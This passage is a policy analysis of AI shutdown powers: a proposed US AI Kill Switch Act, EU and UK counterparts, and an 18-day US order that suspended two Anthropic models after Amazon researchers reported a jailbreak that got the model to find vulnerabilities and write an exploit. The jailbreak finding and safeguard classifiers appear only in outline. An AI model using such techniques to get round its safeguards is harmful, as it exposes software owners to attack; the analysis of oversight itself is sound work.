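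Congress has handled this better in mining. Federal inspectors can close a surface mine immediately if it puts the public in imminent danger, and the Supreme Court upheld that power in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). But an order to stop mining expires after 30 days unless officials hold a public hearing at or near the mine. A shutdown order for an AI model could also expire after 30 days unless the Secretary persuaded a judge that the model was still dangerous. Each renewal should require evidence about the model in its current state.

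An expiry date also has drawbacks. Investigators may need more than 30 days, and a company might withhold information in the hope that the order will expire. A judge could then extend the order for as long as the company was uncooperative. Renewal could also become routine, which would be apparent if officials kept submitting the same reasons with a new date.

### The price of disobeying

The Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied an emergency order, or up to $600 million over 30 days. The company would receive notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it had to pay the fine, but not before it had to switch off the model.

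For a company that only just falls under the AI bill, a $600 million fine is more than a year's revenue from the model. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court refused to let Minnesota enforce its railway rates with penalties so heavy that no company would dare to challenge the rates in court. The AI bill is less oppressive than Minnesota's law because a company can obey a shutdown order while challenging it. But obeying is also very expensive, so the quality of the review matters more than the size of the fine.

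The fine may be too small for the largest companies. A model that brings in more than $7.3 billion a year earns over $20 million a day, so the company could pay the maximum fine out of the revenue it gained by disobeying. The company would still have a strong reason to obey, because the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction and the court could punish anyone who ignored it. Setting the maximum fine as a share of revenue would treat large and small companies more evenly.

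A separate clause may make the penalty ineffective in an emergency. If a violation results from a "technical defect" and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the bill does not count it as a violation. The clause covers emergency orders as well as paperwork, so a company whose shutdown switch failed during a disaster could take up to 30 days to repair it and owe no penalty. That allowance would be sensible if the company had found the fault in a drill rather than an emergency.

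### What a shutdown can break

Shutting down a model costs its developer money and may do irreversible harm to the developer's customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill has raised concerns about whether businesses could keep operating. In a similar failure in 2017, a computer virus called WannaCry locked machines across England's National Health Service, and officials estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

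Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model to pick out brain scans that need urgent attention. In each hospital, the model speeds up treatment for one patient a day, and one in 200 of those patients would die without the faster treatment. Switching the model off would cause five deaths a day, or 35 by the time the Secretary had to answer the developer's request. That is more than three times the number of deaths the bill requires for a covered incident.

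Under the bill, the company must, as far as practicable, tell such users about the order and how it may affect them. The Secretary must also consider requiring companies to be able to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. That could keep the scans going if the earlier version did not have the same fault. But the bill does not require the Secretary to use this option in an order, or to give hospitals time to prepare.

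A better bill would presume that hospitals, power companies and similar users keep access to a safe version of the model, and would make the Secretary explain any order that cut them off. Those users should also have a duty to prepare for losing the model, because a cyberattack or its developer's bankruptcy can make it disappear too. A hospital that cannot work without it for a day is already taking a serious risk with its patients.

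In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), the lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that the switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. This could happen if an enemy stole the means of giving the command, since a single instruction that stops a model everywhere could disrupt hospitals and power companies on the same day. This risk is a reason to protect the command channel and to require two people to confirm an order, but it does not show that a company should be unable to stop its own model.

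Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act clearly specifies who can give the order. It also lists the measures available, but its rule for choosing among them is weak. The objection is strongest on when a shutdown is justified, since loss of control could mean anything from a catastrophe to a deleted software test.

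### The European and British versions

The European Union already has the power to take a model off the market. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to obey its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. A company with sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is what the American bill would charge for 75 days of non-compliance.

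The European power is openly preventive, so the Commission can use it before anything has gone wrong. The Commission may demand measures to reduce a risk only if its evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk on a European scale. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not repeat that condition and requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reads withdrawal and recall as the most extreme response to a breach of the law or a serious systemic risk. That is surely the sensible reading, but the text should have stated it.

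The Commission intends to begin with technical discussions and use its powers if those are not enough. It can also make a developer's promises binding and close the case. The AI Act extends to developers the right to a hearing under the EU's general product safety rules. They normally have at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. This procedure is fair for a model that may become dangerous next year, but it is less clear that the Commission could use it quickly enough against a model that is already attacking a power grid.

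In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power for that situation in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would let ministers take the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk.

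| | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident, with or without damage | Necessity; a serious, substantiated concern for risk-reduction measures | Reasonable belief in a compromised network and a catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | European Commission | Secretary of State |
| Strongest measure | Shutting down the model | Recalling the model | Shutting down the data centre |
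| Built-in expiry | None | None | None |

Sobel's trigger is the best of the three, because it combines an event that has happened with a danger that still exists. The amendment would also require data centres to hold regular emergency drills and the minister to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown. But its review provisions have a flaw. They let the High Court cancel a measure or order compensation when ministers have stepped in because they suspect someone of breaking the rules. They do not expressly extend these remedies to an operator that obeys a shutdown direction, and that operator deserves compensation more than a disobedient one.

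The British government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" in September. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". The government reasoned, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere. This is a good argument against trying to keep a dangerous foreign model out of the country, but a poor one against a power to stop a system running in a British data centre and damaging a British hospital.

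Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, called them a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government preferred to prepare for incidents. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI announced work on a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm and on ways to identify near misses (Narayan, 2026). A week later the government proposed its own amendment. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, and complains that Parliament would have hardly any time to examine the amendment. Inspection restrains a developer much less than a shutdown does, but ministers will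 still need a lawful way to stop anything alarming that an inspector finds.

### The bill's prospects

In late November 2026 the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session before the new Congress meets in January, Broadband Breakfast reported. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that senators from both parties expected no AI bill to advance, although Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce one requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. If Lieu's bill does not pass by early January, it will lapse, and he and Moran will have to reintroduce it and could then add an expiry date.

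## A worked case: the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, a month before Lieu and Moran proposed their bill, the US Commerce Department invoked a law that Congress had written for exports to bar foreign nationals from using two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. The order was preventive restraint, because officials were worried about what hackers might do with the models. The order lasted 18 days, and much of the evidence behind it is still secret.

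### From the executive order to the withdrawal

The White House had begun even earlier to decide who could use Anthropic's strongest models. In April the company announced Mythos Preview, which was so good at hacking that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. According to the blogger thezvi in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access, but the White House said no and the company complied. Thezvi doubted that the White House had any legal say.

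On 2 June President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 30 days for most of a programme to protect government computers and other important systems from attack, and 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing new models. Developers who joined would let the government use a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

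Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that nobody had objected.

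Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned officials that its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Axios and Anthropic give these times for what followed.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon calls officials about the jailbreak; at least five other companies call that evening or on Friday morning |
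| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 12 June that Anthropic would face financial and civil penalties if it did not comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the restriction covered the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its other models running.

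Officials had spent the day trying to get the models taken offline altogether, and a jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everybody and used export controls to do it. That seems right, so it makes sense to judge the letter as a shutdown order, whatever its legal form.

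### How access returned

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and blocks dangerous requests, and says this stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests from programmers.

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, decided that the safeguards were adequate for "certain trusted partners" and allowed them to use Mythos 5 again (letter quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 27 June that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree to restoring access to Fable 5, though other agencies were satisfied. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

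The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic has promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research. The company presents these promises partly as a continuation of existing work and partly as its own proposals. It is unclear whether the government would have lifted the controls without them.

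### From GPT-5.6 to the September accord

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

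Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its own restriction voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI still objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), saying that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

The executive order's voluntary framework was due on 1 August. The government reportedly finished it early that month but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A developer outside the process therefore could not read the terms on which the government would test its model.

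Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same day. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord may make companies more careful, but developers cannot learn from these commitments when officials may stop a release.

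### The ground for stopping Anthropic

Officials gave two reasons for the June order, based on different theories. One was that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were "hardened", which an administration official told Axios might take a few weeks. This is a quarantine argument, because it would apply to any equally dangerous model, even one from a company that had done nothing wrong.

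It is also a serious argument. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, but an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to find and repair them all. A short delay can therefore prevent damage permanently if defenders use the time. The executive order had told agencies to do most of their defensive work by 2 July, so a pause had a natural end at about that date. TechSpot reports that, according to Senator Mark Warner, an official said at a briefing on 11 June that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. No agency has confirmed this. If it is true, the officials who acted the next day had good reason to be frightened.

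But the order did not suit this purpose well, because it took the models away from defenders too. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse it (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). Mythos 5 was already available only to trusted partners doing defensive work, so withdrawing it deprived the country of some of the help it wanted. In his own order, the president had told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools. Officials could have allowed vetted American defenders to use Mythos 5 from the start, as Lutnick did two weeks later.

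It is also unknown whether the hardening was complete when the controls ended. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick relied on safeguards, which are a reason to trust the model. If he had been waiting for stronger government networks, he would have mentioned them.

The government's other reason was Anthropic's conduct. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked the company to fix the problem or pull the model, and that it had refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026).

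If Sacks is right, Ferzan's theory of forfeiture might apply, but only if the company's refusal also meant running a risk without good reason. Anthropic's staff argued during the calls that the technique was simple and worked on other models too. If they believed this after examining the evidence properly, they disagreed with the government in good faith and forfeited nothing, but if they dismissed the warning without checking, they were careless with a very capable model. Which of these happened depends on what officials showed them before the 1 p.m. call, and the two sides' accounts do not make that clear.

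So quarantine is the better ground. Under Nozick's principle Anthropic would probably get no compensation, since it could still sell its other models.

### Whether a general rule existed

No published rule required Anthropic to get permission. The executive order described a voluntary scheme, which did not yet exist on 12 June because the NSA had until August to set the threshold for a covered model. Anthropic had nonetheless done much of what the scheme would involve. It says it worked with the US government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

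The Center for American Progress calls the June letter a "stark contradiction" of the executive order. It was one as policy, but the legal contradiction is less clear. The order says only that its own section on frontier models does not authorise licensing, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. A careful lawyer could have spotted this on 2 June, but hardly anyone would have guessed that Commerce would use export law, since according to Rozenshtein nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

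The order's basis in export law is also doubtful. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, was an "is informed" notice, which the department can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weaknesses. First, the regulation cited in the letter deals with military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Second, inside the United States the rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, but someone who puts a question to Fable 5 receives only an answer and never sees the model's weights or source code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

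Rozenshtein thought the government's authority was at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as help with building a cyberweapon, might be controlled information. But the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use. The department would have had a difficult but not hopeless case in court.

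Officials' later statements came close to setting a rule. One official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order (S&P Global (2026)). A developer that hears this will treat the voluntary scheme as compulsory, and so will bear the burdens of a licensing system without the published terms that would make them easier to justify.

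### The evidence and who saw it

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

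Anthropic also says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. If so, finding one in Fable 5 is almost no evidence that the model is dangerous. Testers would find one in any model, harmless or dangerous, so a model with a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous before the report would still have a 2 per cent chance after it.

The government could answer that a jailbreak matters more in a stronger model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the best human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind safeguards, so a technique that removed them all would have been very dangerous. The dispute is about how much this technique removed. Anthropic says it allowed only routine defensive work. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House had the NSA check Amazon's findings and that the agency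 concluded someone could remove the safeguards. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the department's "evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When members pressed him on who had analysed the model, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, researchers from the centre tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

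Anthropic is not a neutral source, but its claim about other models is specific and others can check it. The government has published nothing comparable. On the public evidence, a pause of a few days would have been reasonable, because officials had a warning from a company that knew the product well, and they needed time to test it. Eighteen days is harder to defend, unless the secret evidence was much stronger than the report. The UK AI Security Institute's test in July, in which Mythos 5 attacked real targets, shows that the underlying model can be dangerous, but it does not support the government's case, because the test ran without the hacking safeguards and officials could not have known the result in June.

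Fable 5 came back with an extra classifier, so nobody can say what would have happened if the original version had stayed online. The calm after 1 July therefore doesn't prove that the order was a mistake either.

The people who saw the evidence were almost all in government or in companies with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic said that on 12 June it had received only verbal evidence from officials, and that it *believed* the report it reviewed was the basis of the order. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, including Ted Lieu, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to request the technical evaluations and ask whether the department had judged every model by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

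### Effects on speech

The government also used export licensing to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. The Electronic Frontier Foundation fought those controls on behalf of Daniel Bernstein, and it argues that restricting AI models raises the same concerns about free expression. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Bernstein wanted to publish source code for other people to read, while Anthropic was selling a service and kept its weights private.

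The readers have a better claim. People used Fable 5 to write and look things up, and the order stopped all of that to prevent some hacking. Because the government's reason was unrelated to anyone's opinions, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would then have to explain why it needed to block essays about history to keep people from exploiting software, when Anthropic could block cybersecurity requests separately. One of Anthropic's customers has also argued in court that the models and their answers are informational materials, a category Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

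There is no public sign that officials asked either company to change its models' answers on political topics. The Center for American Progress fears that an administration could secretly demand such changes as a condition of release. That is speculation, but outsiders cannot rule it out while the framework is unpublished.

### The chance to contest the order

Anthropic had no hearing before an independent decision-maker on 12 June, and none was scheduled afterwards. The published accounts of the letter mention no expiry date. The company may not have known what it had to do to get the controls lifted. House members did not know, and asked Lutnick for the criteria, the timeline and the name of whoever would decide. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said that the law did not require them to. Even the modest checks inside the executive branch were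 therefore missing at the start, although by late June several agencies had to agree before Fable 5 could return.

The order would have been difficult to challenge in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies. A challenger generally has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a company that used the models, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left little for a judge to vacate.

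Anthropic negotiated an end to the order after 18 days, so the order did much less damage than if it had lasted a year. But a company that gets its product back by negotiation has a strong reason to promise whatever officials want, and no judge decides whether they were entitled to it. Officials might not have met with a small laboratory that lacked Anthropic's money and contacts.

### The supply-chain dispute and suspicion of retaliation

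Many people suspected that the order was a punishment, because Anthropic was already fighting another part of the government. The company had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which, according to EFF, effectively barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with it. A court had temporarily blocked those sanctions before the June order.

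The later rulings differ. In August a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

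Neither court ruled on the export controls. The California ruling makes it reasonable to ask the same administration for more proof of good faith, but it concerns the Pentagon, and the Commerce Department sent the June letter. The appeals ruling gives the government only limited support, because a real security concern about military suppliers does not show that there was one about Fable 5.

The other evidence is mixed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order and said it vindicated the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was completely unrelated. Amazon, which made the complaint, had invested in Anthropic and had little to gain from hurting it. The controls ended within three weeks, and OpenAI, which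 had no such quarrel with the administration, also had to hold back a model.

Retaliation may have been part of the motive, though it seems a poor explanation of the whole episode. But the government chose a procedure that gave it no way to clear itself of that suspicion. If it had published the test and applied it to Anthropic's rivals, the company's history with the Pentagon would hardly matter.

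### Critics who want different remedies

In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal in an essay earlier that month, including protection against political favouritism. This support for regulation makes Anthropic's complaint about the procedure look less self-serving than it would if the company had opposed all regulation, though Anthropic would still prefer a process it could win.

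Three outside critics agree that the government had created a licensing system in all but name. They disagree about what should replace it.

Transformer, a publication about AI, comes closest to defending the order's aim. It says truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, because private companies should not decide which risks everyone else must bear. It objects that this decision was arbitrary and came after customers had started to rely on the model. It wants formal tests, agreed thresholds and a new law for the purpose, which together would amount to a proper licensing scheme.

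In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) regards Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval as a bad model for AI. But he thinks the June process might be worse, since the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and hear appeals. He wants Congress to pass a narrow law that covers only significant risks and puts regulators under firm constitutional checks. This would restrain fewer careful developers than Transformer's approach. But a narrow law may miss a danger its drafters did not foresee, and officials would then be tempted to use export controls again.

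The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that another administration might legitimately have done the same thing to Mythos. It would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The override is the weakest part. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A restriction that expires unless Congress or a judge extends it would avoid this problem. The think tank also wants these limits to apply whichever legal authority the president uses. Otherwise, a careful new statute would achieve little, because officials could avoid it by sending another export letter.

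### How the same restraint could have been easier to defend

Officials could have handled 12 June better without any new law. They could have given Anthropic the Amazon report and the NSA's findings, showing the secret parts only to staff with security clearance, and asked for an answer by a fixed hour. They could have left Mythos 5 with its American partners. They also had a milder option than shutting down Fable 5, which can pass blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic could have sent every cybersecurity request there for a few weeks while its engineers worked on the classifier, and everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. If the company had refused, or the NSA had shown that the barrier did not work at all, a full suspension would have been much easier to justify.

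The letter should also have stated its real reason and an end date. If the purpose was to protect government systems, the order could have expired on 2 July, when most of the defensive work was due, unless officials showed they needed longer. A published summary could have explained this without describing the jailbreak. The testing centre should also have run the same tests on GPT-5.5 and the other leading models in the first week. If those models had performed equally well, the government would have had to restrict them too or lift the restrictions on Fable 5.

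Other changes require legislation. A statute should specify which abilities make a model subject to restraint, so that developers can check before launch, and should give the power to restrain models to an agency with technical staff. An emergency order should go within three days to a judge who can read classified evidence, and customers such as Legion should be able to take part. Congress would also have to bar the use of export law to shut down models domestically, or at least attach the same safeguards to that use.

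Anthropic might still have lost under these rules. If the NSA's evidence was as strong as Warner's account suggests, a judge could well have kept Fable 5 offline for the full 18 days, and the company would have had much less reason to complain.
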